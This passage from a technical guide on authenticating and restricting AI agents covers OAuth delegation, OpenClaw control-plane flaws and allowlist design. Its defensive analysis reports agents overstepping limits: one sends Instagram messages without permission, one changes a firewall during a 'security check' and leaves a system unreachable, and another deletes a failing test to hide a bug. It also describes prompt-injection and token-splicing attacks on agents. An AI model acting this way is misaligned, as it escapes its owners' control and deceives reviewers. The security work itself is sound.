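The application can't reuse a grant at a third company. Each further service needs a new grant or another mechanism, so the tracker can't use Alice's authority elsewhere. Parecki and colleagues allow the grant to contain an `act` field but leave its rules to future work, and they warn against treating the application's identity as the actor's. If one application contains both the repair agent and the release-notes agent, the tracker may not be able to identify which one is calling.

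The grant is a specialised form of a more general method that Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) describe in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. Each time a request crosses into another organisation, the client exchanges its token for a grant in its own organisation, then exchanges that grant for a token in the other organisation.

#### How far the documents have got

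Alice's team can use token exchange today if its token server supports it. The other documents are at very different stages of the IETF's process. The table uses the latest known revision of each.

| Document | Stage | Date of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Proposed Standard | Published in 2020 |
| Identity and authorisation chaining | In the publication queue as a Proposed Standard | 19 July 2026 |
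| Transaction Tokens | Working-group consensus; submission for approval planned for December 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Identity Assertion grant | Working-group draft | 21 May 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | Individual draft | 22 May 2026 |
| Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0 | Individual draft | 6 June 2026 |

Drafts expire within six months unless somebody posts a new revision. The May revisions of the Identity Assertion grant and Transaction Tokens for Agents expired in late November, and the Delegation Chain draft expires on 8 December. Expiry doesn't mean the IETF rejected an idea, but nobody should build on an individual draft as if it were a settled standard.

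In a May message to the working group, Parecki (2026) mentioned feedback from several implementers building parts of the Identity Assertion grant. *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) describes a live public demonstration, authgent, that implements earlier revisions of identity chaining and Transaction Tokens. The report comes from the authgent project itself, and a demonstration is weak evidence of how the designs will handle a large company's traffic.

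### The 2025 proposal for authenticated delegation

Much of this work follows a plan that South and colleagues proposed in January 2025 in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. The plan extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token links the two and specifies what the agent may do for that user. A service can then verify the person, the agent and the permission separately.

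They also wanted people to state limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into precise access rules for somebody to review. Alice might write "fix bugs in orders but stay away from customer data". A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, whereas a model that rereads the sentence on every request may interpret it differently.

The later drafts use existing mechanisms for much of this, but there is still no agreed form of delegation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. So even if a token server names the repair agent correctly, the receiving service could misread or ignore the field.

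The OpenID Foundation objects that OAuth provides tokens without establishing which issuers to trust. A delegation token from an unknown issuer is of little use, even if it describes the agent carefully. Companies often address this gap with manually maintained lists and unsigned tool descriptions, which don't scale to many organisations.

A commenter on NIST's post objects that permissions "control the reach" of an agent but not what the agent does with the access it has. This applies to delegated tokens as well as the agent's own.

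### When an agent in the middle is dishonest

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 write-up for the OAuth working group, describes how an agent could join parts of two unrelated chains. Suppose the company also has a release agent, which puts new versions into production. An attacker hijacks the repair agent and finds a copy of the release agent's token in a shared log. The repair agent then submits Alice's token as the subject and the release agent's token as the actor.

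Both tokens are genuine, so a token server that checks each one separately, without checking that they belong together, may issue a properly signed token in which the release agent acts for Alice. Alice and the release agent are both allowed to deploy to production, so the overlap of their rights includes it. The bug fix didn't need production access, but the token server can withhold that access only if it limits the new token to what the original task allowed.

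A false name in the chain is a problem even if services shouldn't rely on earlier actors, because, according to the write-up, companies use the chain in audits and policy checks regardless of the standard's advice. The main danger in Alice's case is that the false name is listed as the current actor, which the code host is entitled to rely on.

The write-up relies on the text of the standard and hypothetical scenarios, so it doesn't establish how many real token servers have the weakness. The risk is still credible. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine a valid subject token with an unrelated actor token to overstate the actor's authority. The write-up also cites a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer's system they came from.

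Alice's team can use the existing standard to close most of the gap. Its token server should require the actor to match the program making the request and refuse any actor that `may_act` does not name. It should also refuse a scope wider than the subject token's. Only the scope limit still holds if the release agent is itself hijacked and cooperates.

Several drafts would add signed evidence. In the one by Liu and colleagues, the token server signs a record of each hop, the delegating agent can sign it too, and each hop's scope can be no wider than the previous one's. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each visible hop. These records would make a delegation chain harder to fake, but a hijacked agent can still sign with its own key, so a valid signature doesn't show that the agent should have delegated.

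### Chains that leave the company

The OpenID Foundation gives the example of a personal assistant that contacts a vendor's customer-service agent, which in turn contacts a delivery company's agent. The delivery company may see only the vendor's agent and have no way to identify the customer who started the request. If it receives the whole chain, it learns about people and business relationships that it may not need to know about.

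Identity chaining can pass the information from one company to the next, but it doesn't ensure that they interpret it the same way. The vendor may use a different identifier for the customer, or define "read an order" more broadly. Revocation is also harder, because if the customer dismisses the assistant, the vendor's token server and every server further along must be notified.

The Coalition for Secure AI asks companies to at least limit the scope and lifetime of any authority they delegate to outside agents. Alice's company can't control how a vendor's agent behaves, but it can limit that agent to five minutes of access to one bug report.

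### One agent, several people

Suppose Ben and Chloe both give the repair agent work in the same chat channel. The program around the agent has to request a separate token for each person's task. If it keeps Ben's token in memory and uses it for Chloe's next request, the service will treat her request as validly delegated by Ben. When two people ask for something together, the safe choice is to allow only what both are permitted to do, even if that denies Ben data he could have got alone.

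Separate tokens don't separate what the agent remembers. The agent could read the staging database for Ben in the morning and answer Chloe from its notes in the afternoon without contacting the database again, so no service would receive a request it could refuse. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a similar failure, in which an analytics agent reuses one customer's data in another customer's workflow. Alice's team should keep separate notes and working folders for people with different rights, or start each task without either.

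### After the person has gone

An agent that works at night can't ask Alice to log in again. Token exchange allows the token server to issue a refresh token for this, and the Identity Assertion grant lets an identity provider accept a refresh token in place of a new login. Transaction Tokens let an internal program start a scheduled task for a user if the token service authorises it. The draft describes this as impersonation.

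All three can outlast the reason for the permission. If Alice leaves the company and the agent has a refresh token valid for 90 days, the agent could keep acting for her until the token expires, unless somebody revokes it or the token server checks her status. The server should therefore confirm at every renewal that Alice still works there and still has the rights she passed on.

For routine night work, the agent should usually act under its own name, with only the rights shared by everyone allowed to schedule the work. The log would then be accurate, and if Alice left, only the owner's name in the registry would change. A task that depends on Alice's personal rights can wait until morning.

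### Whether consent to a job covers each act

Alice may have approved "fix bugs in the orders repository". If the agent deletes a failing test to hide the bug, its token is valid and the action is within scope. The token proves that she let the agent edit the repository, but not that she wanted that edit. Another commenter on NIST's post attributes the difficulty to the difference between permission "at the start" and permission as the work changes.

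Asking the user to approve every step would bring back consent fatigue. Liu and colleagues propose that the token server pause a delegation for the user's approval in selected cases, such as a first delegation to a new agent, a high-risk operation or a move into another organisation. NIST points to "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. One plan is easier to judge than twenty separate prompts, but approving it limits the agent only if the software refuses actions outside the plan.

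Alice's team can rely on a colleague's review for an ordinary code change because the pull request shows the exact edit before it takes effect. An irreversible action needs its own approval, and the request should show the approver the real target and amount. The approver could not tell from a permission to "manage storage" that the agent was about to delete a volume and its backups.

### Consumer agents and connected accounts

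People who use personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse face the same problems without an identity team. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects.

When a user approves an agent's access through OAuth, a shop or mail provider can identify the application and restrict or revoke its token. If the agent instead uses the user's password or logged-in browser, the service may see only the user. NIST considers consumer agents a harder case than agents inside a company because a business has little control over a visitor's agent and may struggle to tell it from a person.

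The overlap rule is also weaker here, because the user's rights over their own accounts are nearly unlimited and nobody else sets the agent's rights. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read the user's inbox may be able to get into accounts the user never connected. A careful user could give the agent a separate mailbox and a payment card with a low limit, but most people won't go to that trouble.

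The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be tied to a user's identity. A shop could then recognise both the customer and the agent without the customer handing over a password. NIST describes this work as in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is easier, which is probably right, since typing a password into a chat takes a few seconds.

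### Trying to break the delegation

A reviewer can test the company's delegation with harmless requests and a decoded copy of each token.

| Attempt | Result if the delegation works |
|---|---|
| Ask for a fix as Alice and decode the agent's token | Alice is the subject and the repair agent is the actor |
| Repeat the exchange without an actor token | The token server refuses, or policy explicitly permits impersonation for that service |
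| Ask the agent, as Chloe, to read staging | The database refuses |
| Ask again just after the agent has read staging for Ben | The agent has no notes or files from Ben's task |
| Pair Alice's token with another agent's | The token server refuses |
| Ask for a wider scope at the second hop | The token server refuses or grants no more than the first token allowed |
| Disable a test user while a scheduled task is running | The agent can't renew its access, and existing tokens stop working within their stated lifetime |

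## Authenticating whoever commands and configures the agent

When Alice asks the repair agent for a fix, the tokens it requests name her as the person it is acting for. If an outsider takes over her session at the control plane, the tokens for the outsider's tasks will name her too, and the services will accept them. The control plane therefore has to authenticate everyone who sends a task or changes a setting.

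### What control of an agent includes

Suppose Alice's team directs the agent through a dashboard on `build-7` and a chat channel. Between them, the two offer these operations.

| Operation | Ordinary use | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a task | Ben asks for a fix to bug 4127 | Ask for anything the agent's credentials permit |
| Change tool permissions | Alice lets the agent read a shared library | Remove the limits on the agent |
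| Approve an action | Alice allows one write to that library | Approve the intruder's own requests |
| Install an extension | Ben adds a connector for the issue tracker | Run the intruder's code beside the agent |
| Read the configuration | Ben checks which model the agent uses | Find secrets and the addresses of other systems |
| Pair a device | Alice connects her phone to the dashboard | Keep access after the team closes the original way in |

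An intruder who can only send tasks can misuse everything the agent can do. One who can also change permissions or install extensions can do anything the agent's credentials and machine allow. Narrow tokens would still keep this intruder out of production, but not out of the orders repository.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run themselves and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, shows how this goes wrong in practice. Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, then renamed it Moltbot and finally OpenClaw in January 2026. Its central program, the Gateway, is a control plane, not the kind of tool gateway described in earlier sections. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares the authority its owner delegated to it.

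*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories (notices of flaws) filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The Gateway's connection interface had the most, with 121, of which 54 were critical or high in severity. The interface for incoming chat messages had 119. Together, these routes by which people and devices reach the agent accounted for just over half of the advisories. The counts reflect where researchers looked and don't measure attacks.

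In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of failure reports, access problems make up the largest share of the classified weaknesses, at 35.3%. That category is broader than the control plane because it also includes agents that exceed their permissions. For example, one user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Instagram without permission.

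### Four flaws in OpenClaw

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in OpenClaw's control page, the web page where a user manages the agent. The page took the Gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without asking, and sent it the user's stored token. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, an attacker who collected the token could change the victim's sandbox and tool policies and run commands. The flaw also affected installations that accepted connections only from their own machine, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection.

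Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency noted in early February that a proof of concept existed and rated the technical impact as total, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). A program should send credentials only to addresses set in advance, never to one taken from a link.

CVE-2026-28472 was a mistake in the order of checks. The Gateway has to verify the identity of each device that connects, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes how it could skip this step if the device sent a token, before checking whether the token was valid. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, rates the severity 9.8 out of 10 and warns that attackers could gain operator access, OpenClaw's term for the right to use the control plane. Version 2026.2.2 fixed the flaw. Code should relax one check only after another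 has succeeded, so testers need to try a wrong token as well as a missing one.

The Gateway's control page loads some settings when it starts. Before version 2026.4.22, anyone who could reach the address of those settings could read them without a valid token, including sensitive ones, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44994* (2026). VulnCheck's *Authentication Bypass in Gateway Control UI Bootstrap Config Endpoint* rates the flaw as medium severity, with a score of 6.3. Attackers could not use it to change the settings. Developers can easily overlook an address like this because it seems to be part of the login page. A control plane should refuse every request by default, except for a short list of what anyone may load before logging in.

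CVE-2026-53817 involved pairing, which registers a device so that it can connect later with its own token. In some installations, the Gateway trusted signs that a pairing request came from a local user, and a caller could fake those signs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) notes that the caller already needed some access to the network or the control page. But a guest with temporary access could obtain a lasting administrator token. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, which reproduces the full advisory, this token could keep working after the owner replaced the shared token, unless the owner also removed the device. Version 2026.5.22 fixed the flaw. When Alice's team replaces a secret, it therefore also needs to review every credential that people obtained with the old one.

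Replacing a token could fail in simpler ways too. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) explains that before version 2026.4.15, a running Gateway could keep accepting an old token because it read its settings only at start-up. OSV's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026) describes another case, in which connections already open stayed open after the token changed.

### Authenticating every route, including local ones

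Alice's team should first list every way to reach its control plane: the dashboard, its programming interface, the command-line tool, the chat channel and requests from other services. All of them need authentication, even a port that accepts connections only from `build-7`, because any program on that machine, or a web page open in a browser there, can try to connect to it. The agent's shell tool may also be able to reach the port, so the team should block the network route to it from the container where shell commands run.

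A local address is weak evidence of who sent a request. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a post for the security company Bitsight, describes users who put OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy, which receives requests from the internet and forwards them to a local program. Every forwarded request appeared to come from OpenClaw's own machine, which could let anyone use the control panel without authenticating. Cruz also found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as an authentication token, which is too weak to protect anything.

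The control plane also has to check the origin of each browser connection, which is the site the page came from. Dashboards often keep a connection open through WebSocket, a protocol for sending messages in both directions. The browser includes the page's origin when it opens the connection, but the server has to refuse unfamiliar origins. If the server accepts any origin, a page on an unrelated site can try to connect to the control plane from Alice's browser. A login is still necessary, because programs other than browsers can send any origin.

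In a chat channel, the messaging service authenticates the sender and the control plane has to read the result correctly. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's connectors for 15 messaging services repeated the mistake of matching lists of permitted senders against names that users can change. If Alice's team lists her by display name, Chloe could rename herself and give orders as Alice. The list should instead contain the permanent account number that the service assigns. A test in OpenClaw's Telegram connector used to check that listing a username worked. After the fix, the test passes only if the connector refuses to match by username. Many messaging services also sign the requests they deliver, and the control plane should verify those signatures, since otherwise anyone who finds the receiving address can forge a message.

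### Devices and tokens

A paired device should prove its identity with a private key whenever it connects, much as the agent does with its SPIFFE certificate. The control plane then looks up the permissions approved for that key and ignores anything else the device claims. For a few versions in February, OpenClaw let a caller with the shared token attach an unapproved device and claim administrator rights for it, according to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j*.

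OpenClaw now divides control of the Gateway into eight permissions, including reading, writing, administration, pairing and approvals (*Identity and roles*). A device that asks for more access than it had before needs a new approval, and the Gateway refuses any method that its developers have not classified.

Dividing permissions helps only if nobody can turn a narrow one into a broad one. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* (2026) described how a caller with only the pairing permission could create an administrator token for a device already approved at that level. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, someone who approves an operator's device can now grant only permissions they hold.

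The team also has to check each permission on every route to the same change. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a client that was allowed to send messages but not to administer the Gateway. The Gateway blocked the client from editing the configuration directly, but the client could still use a chat command to add people to the list of those allowed to message the agent. The check is safest in the code that saves the change, because every route ends there.

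Operators and agents need different tokens. Alice's operator token can widen the repair agent's permissions, so the agent must never hold it. The control plane should also refuse the agent's own token for every administrative operation. OpenClaw treats anyone who has its shared token as a trusted operator, and some of its interfaces grant the full default set of permissions even to a caller who asks for fewer. If Alice put that token in a script so that the agent could report its progress, the agent might also be able to approve its own actions.

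### Keeping policy where the agent cannot write

An agent that can edit its own permissions has no firm limits, and it can cause harm even without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a basic security check. The agent took a series of steps that each looked reasonable, but together they changed the firewall, stopped services and left the system unreachable. OpenClaw's configuration also lets users turn off sandboxing and plugin signature verification, which makes it an attractive target for hidden instructions.

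OpenClaw used to let agents change parts of that configuration through a tool and protected the sensitive parts with a denylist. In April, OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reported that the list omitted sandbox policy, the Gateway's own authentication and plugin settings, among other settings. The developers added the missing entries in version 2026.4.20. But the configuration had grown faster than the hand-kept list, and OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) covers further gaps, including settings for running commands and forwarding credentials. The denylist had the same weakness as Alice's list, which forbids `prod-db` but omits `prod-db-2`. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist of a few harmless settings.

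By September, OpenClaw had removed the tool's ability to write configuration. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes the replacement, in which an agent requests changes through a separate tool. If the agent is running with restricted permissions, a person has to approve the request. Full access is the default and lets permitted changes go through without a prompt, so a team that wants human approval has to turn on the restrictions first.

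None of this helps if the agent can edit the configuration file. OpenClaw advises treating anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator, and an agent with a shell tool may well be able to. Alice's team should store the policy under a different operating-system user or on a different machine, and give the repair agent's container read access at most. They should not keep it in the orders repository, because the agent can edit every file there. Even if policy changes only take effect after a merge, someone reviewing a long pull request about exports may not notice one extra line in a settings file.

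### A second channel for wider permissions

If somebody steals Alice's dashboard session and the dashboard can both request and approve changes, authentication cannot stop the thief from controlling the agent. With a second channel, approval has to come through a route the requester does not control, such as a prompt on Ben's phone that he confirms with a passkey.

With a third-party OpenClaw plugin documented in kleinpanic's *Plugin API*, the agent proposes a configuration change and gives a reason. The plugin checks the resulting configuration and posts a summary of the changes in Discord, with buttons to approve or deny them. This works as long as the agent can't access the approver's Discord account, for example by controlling their browser and pressing the button itself.

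Only changes that widen permissions need this treatment, such as adding a tool, repository, network address or operator, extending a token's lifetime, or weakening the sandbox. If the software cannot determine whether a change widens permissions, it should treat the change as if it does. Anyone on the team should be able to narrow permissions immediately, so that they can stop an agent that is deleting files even if Ben is asleep. Requests to widen permissions are also rare enough that people may actually read them.

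### How the OSSASAI requirements compare

The *Open Security Standard for Agentic Systems* (OSSASAI) has four requirements for control planes. A project named GenSecAI publishes the standard, now at version 0.2.0, under an open licence and describes it as vendor-neutral and community-driven. It uses the formal "MUST" and "SHOULD" of internet standards, but no regulator or established standards body appears to have adopted it, so compliance is voluntary. OWASP (2025), which has a longer record in software security, includes identity and privilege abuse in its top ten risks for agents. Unlike that list, OSSASAI gives settings and tests for each requirement.

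| Step for Alice's team | OSSASAI control-plane requirement |
|---|---|
| Authenticate every route | CP-01: no public exposure by default. CP-02: strong authentication, by token, single sign-on or client certificate. CP-03: no trust in forwarded addresses from unknown proxies |
| Check the origin of browser connections | None |
| Validate device identity | Partly CP-02, if the team chooses client certificates |
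| Separate operator and agent tokens | CP-04 |
| Keep policy where the agent cannot write | Partly CP-04, which bars agent tokens from administrative operations |
| Use a second channel for wider permissions | None |

A Gateway that listened only locally and required a token could have met CP-01 and CP-02 in January and still had CVE-2026-25253, which exposed the token through the browser. CP-03 and CP-04 apply only at the upper two of the framework's three assurance levels. Leaving CP-04 out of the lowest level seems a mistake, because a hidden instruction can mislead a hobbyist's agent as easily as a bank's.

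OSSASAI also provides little independent support for OpenClaw's approach, because its statement of principles closely matches a passage in OpenClaw's documentation and its example tests use OpenClaw's default port. The tests are still a useful start for Alice's team, which would have to adapt the addresses and commands to its own system.

### Control panels open to the internet

Several companies that scan the internet counted OpenClaw control panels in early 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the control page's title and found that the number rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Cruz instead probed OpenClaw's default port across the whole internet every day. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Techzine reported SecurityScorecard's counts, and an article on longform.social compared later figures.

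| Date in 2026 | Count | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Page title | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 distinct instances in total | Daily probe of the default port | Cruz |
| 9 February | 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries | Scan for control panels | SiliconANGLE |
| February | 40,214, of which 23,505 showed an active control panel | Page icon | Techzine |
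| 31 March | 63,070 | Fingerprint of the application's responses | longform.social |

The number of instances found depends heavily on the counting method. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 by page title and 40,214 by page icon during the same investigation, though some of that increase was real growth. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a figure of more than 500,000 for late March, about eight times the 31 March count, and attributes it only to "live checks". The 31 March count is safer to use because it has a stated method and an exact date.

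A scanner can reach a panel without being able to control it, and Censys found that most still required a token. But SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to attackers running their own commands, and a token doesn't help much if the software has a flaw like CVE-2026-28472. All these counts are at least eight months old, so they are better evidence of how quickly people exposed a new tool than of how many panels are open in December.

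Attackers look for them. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on the default port and received the first probes within minutes, some aimed at the Gateway rather than the model. By summer, the attacks may have become less targeted. James Brine's *Weekly Report for 2026-07-01 to 2026-07-08* (2026) recorded 37 attackers at decoy OpenClaw dashboards over eight days, and 97.3% of the attacks were generic probes.

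### Whether a single-user tool needs all this

Someone who runs an assistant on their own laptop may see little need for authentication because they are its only user. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator, or one team whose members trust each other, per Gateway, and it runs commands without approval prompts by default. The project doesn't consider that default a vulnerability, and it advises people who don't trust each other to run separate Gateways.

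Part of this is right. If malicious software already runs under Alice's account, it can probably read her operator token, and a login on the local port won't stop it. Named roles and a second approver add work without much benefit for someone working alone.

But a tool with one user still receives input from other people. An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-25253 just by getting the user to open a link, even if the tool listened only locally. Attackers can also use prompt injection. OpenClaw's developers accept this, and the advisory on configuration changes states that the model is not a trusted principal.

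Tools designed for local use also tend to become reachable from other machines. *ASTELD* attributes OpenClaw's exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud hosting and deliberate choice. Cruz describes users who wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere and removed one protection after another until it worked. Techzine instead reports SecurityScorecard's view that OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole network by default, while Censys describes a local default. Whichever is right, users can't assume that software is private because its designers intended it to be.

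A single user can therefore leave out the roles and the colleague with a phone, but should keep a strong token on the local port, the origin check and a policy file that the agent cannot edit. These take little effort after the first day. If the agent can spend money or delete backups, the user's own phone can serve as the second channel.

### Testing the control plane

A reviewer can run these tests on a copy of the control plane that has no real credentials.

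1. Scan it from outside the company network. It should not answer.
2. From `build-7` itself, request every address and open a WebSocket connection, first without a token and then with an invented one. Only the login page should load.
3. Open a connection from a page on an unapproved test site while Alice is logged in. The control plane should refuse it.
4. Send a request through the company's reverse proxy. The log should name the person who sent it and not treat the request as local.
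5. Rename a test account in the chat channel to "Alice" and send a task. The agent should not receive it.
6. As Ben, with permission to send tasks but not to administer, try to change a tool permission from the dashboard, the command line and the chat channel. All three should refuse.
7. Use the agent's token to change the configuration, then try to edit the policy file from the agent's shell tool. Both attempts should fail.
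8. As Alice, request access to a second repository. Nothing should change until the approver confirms it on the second channel. Then remove the access, which should take effect immediately.
9. Pair a test device, leave a session open and replace the shared token. The session should close, and the test device should appear on a list from which Alice can remove it.

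## Writing a strict allowlist

Once outsiders cannot change the repair agent's permissions, its safety depends on which permissions Alice's team grants. The team should start with an empty allowlist, so every request fails, and add an entry only when a task needs it.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 basing access on "permission rather than exclusion". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes them and observes that coding agents routinely do the opposite, inheriting broad access on installation.

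An allowlist is safer than a denylist when Alice forgets something, as in the `prod-db-2` example. It also takes less work to write, because she only has to know the agent's job. Suppose the code host's MCP server offers 40 tools and the agent needs five. With a denylist, someone has to judge correctly whether each of the other 35 is harmful, and do the same for every tool the server adds later. But an allowlist is only as strict as its broadest entry. If it permits any shell command, Alice still has to foresee every harmful action.

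### Building the policy, one level at a time

**Tools.** The agent has been using a shell tool, mainly to run tests. Alice leaves it off the allowlist and adds a narrower tool, `run_tests`. The finished list has twelve tools for reading bug reports, working on code, running tests, querying staging and opening pull requests.

An allowlist that checks tool names but not arguments is weak. Permitting `query_staging` permits every query it accepts, including one for the whole customer table. Podala Narasimha gives an example from server management, where an agent may have good reason to change how many copies of a service are running, but setting the number to zero switches the service off. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared a filter that checked only tool names with their own system, which also checks arguments. The name filter stopped fewer attacks and prevented more tasks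 from being completed, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

Arguments are easiest to check when they have a fixed form. Alice's team gives `query_staging` separate fields for the table, columns, filter and number of rows, because the gateway would have to parse a free-form database command before checking it.

**Files and tables.** *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent fixing a failing test does not also get write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the code. The repair agent may therefore edit only `src/` and `tests/`. The gateway must resolve a file's real location before checking it against the allowlist, because a link inside `src/` can point outside it. In staging, the agent can access only four columns of one table. *Authorization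 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the amount of data a tool returns as a separate level of authorization, so Alice also limits the number of rows.

Podala Narasimha's design blocks all outgoing network connections from the agent except those to the tool gateway, the model provider and the DNS resolver. It lists outside services by domain name because their IP addresses change. Alice's agent doesn't need a direct connection to the model provider, because the credential broker makes that connection.

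The finished policy looks like this.

```yaml
default: refuse

tools:
  list_issues:       {project: orders}
  read_issue:        {project: orders}
  list_files:        {path: [src/, tests/, docs/]}
  search_code:       {path: [src/, tests/, docs/]}
  read_file:         {path: [src/, tests/, docs/]}
  edit_file:         {path: [src/, tests/]}
  show_diff:         {repository: orders}
  run_tests:         {suite: [unit, exports]}
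  read_test_log:     {run: started by this task}
  query_staging:
    table: orders
    columns: [id, status, item_count, created_at]
    rows: at most 50 per call and 200 per task
  push_branch:
    repository: orders
    branch: repair/*
    changed_files: [src/, tests/]
  open_pull_request: {repository: orders, from: repair/*, into: main}

network:
  agent container:   [tool gateway, credential broker]
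  test container:    []
```

### Three requests

The agent is working on the bug in which exports fail for orders with no items. It makes three requests.

| Request | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `query_staging`: 20 rows from `orders`, showing `id` and `item_count`, where the count is zero | The tool, table, columns and row count are all on the list | Allowed |
| `query_staging`: 50 rows from `customers`, all columns | No entry permits this table | Refused |
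| `edit_file`: in `src/exports/access.py`, remove the check that customers can export only their own orders | The tool and the path are both on the list | Allowed |

The request for `customers` came from a hidden instruction in the bug report. The gateway refused it because the table was not on the allowlist, so it did not have to detect the attack.

The edit to `access.py` is the harmful one. It may even make the exports work, and the bug report may have suggested it as the fix. The agent has to be able to edit files in `src/`, and no rule about paths can separate a good edit from a bad one, so a colleague has to notice the missing check when reviewing the pull request. Shi and colleagues likewise say that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Agents can also overstep without an attacker. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do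 It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace.

### Permitted steps that do harm together

Twelve tools can be called in 144 ordered pairs, counting a tool followed by itself, and in 1,728 sequences of three. Nobody will review all of these by hand, and most of the policy's rules apply to one call at a time.

Alice can reduce the work by labelling her tools. Podala Narasimha describes three properties that can cause serious harm when one session combines them: the agent reads text that an outsider may have written, it can reach private data or powerful tools, and it can send information out or make changes. The programmer Simon Willison popularised this idea, and Meta formalised it as the "Agents Rule of Two". Removing any one property sharply limits what a successful injection can do.

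| Property | Tools in the policy |
|---|---|
| Reads text that outsiders can write | `list_issues`, `read_issue` |
| Reads private data | `query_staging` |
| Sends information where others can read it | `push_branch`, `open_pull_request` |

Only two of the 144 pairs move staging data out directly. Both start with `query_staging`, followed by either `push_branch` or `open_pull_request`. The two calls don't have to be adjacent, because query results stay in the model's context for the rest of the task. The agent could also copy the data into a test file and push that.

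Refusing these pairs would make the agent useless, since it reads staging to understand a bug and then opens a pull request to fix it. Alice's team instead limits the data to the four permitted columns, which contain no names or addresses, so there is little to leak. If a bug requires customers' addresses, the gateway can record that the task has read them and hold its branch and pull request until a person has looked at both.

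*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several systems that keep this kind of history. One of them, Bounded Agents, tracks a session's past actions and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations. Its guarantee assumes that the written restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on one request at a time. Budgets matter because small permissions add up. At 50 rows per call, 200 calls would return 10,000 rows, so the policy also sets a total for each task.

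A history of tool calls still doesn't show how the model turned untrusted text into a tool-call argument. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a monitor cannot observe this step if it sees only what goes into and out of the tools.

`edit_file` and `run_tests` are also dangerous together, because the agent can write a test that runs any code. That code could change the build settings, which `edit_file` isn't allowed to touch, and the agent could then use `push_branch` to send the change to the code host. To guard against this, Alice's team runs the tests on a disposable copy of the code, in a container with no network access or credentials. `push_branch` also refuses any branch that changes files outside `src/` and `tests/`.

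### How lists of permitted commands fail

Many coding agents keep a shell tool and check each command against a list. Such lists have failed in a few recurring ways.

Build tools, package installers and test runners start other programs, often ones the project supplies, so allowing one of these commands also allows whatever it starts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Alice's team can replace such commands with narrow tools like `run_tests`. If the agent needs a general command, the team should confine everything it starts to a container with no secrets or network access.

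Other allowlists compare text without parsing it. A check on the start of a command line can miss later commands, because the shell interprets the whole line. The safest remedy is to avoid the shell and pass the program's name and each argument as separate values. If that isn't possible, the checker needs to parse the line exactly as the shell does, check every part and refuse anything it cannot parse.

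Many coding agents also read settings from the project folder, and those settings may add tools or permit commands. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) cites the Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54135, in which a hidden instruction led to the creation of a configuration file for MCP servers, which let an attacker run code on the machine. The agent should ignore any project setting that widens its permissions, and `edit_file` should not have access to the project's configuration files.

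A file may change after the gateway checks it but before it runs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* therefore recommends that checks cover the delay between approving a command and executing it. The gateway can save a hash of each script it checks and run a script only if its hash matches the saved one.

### Pinning tool descriptions

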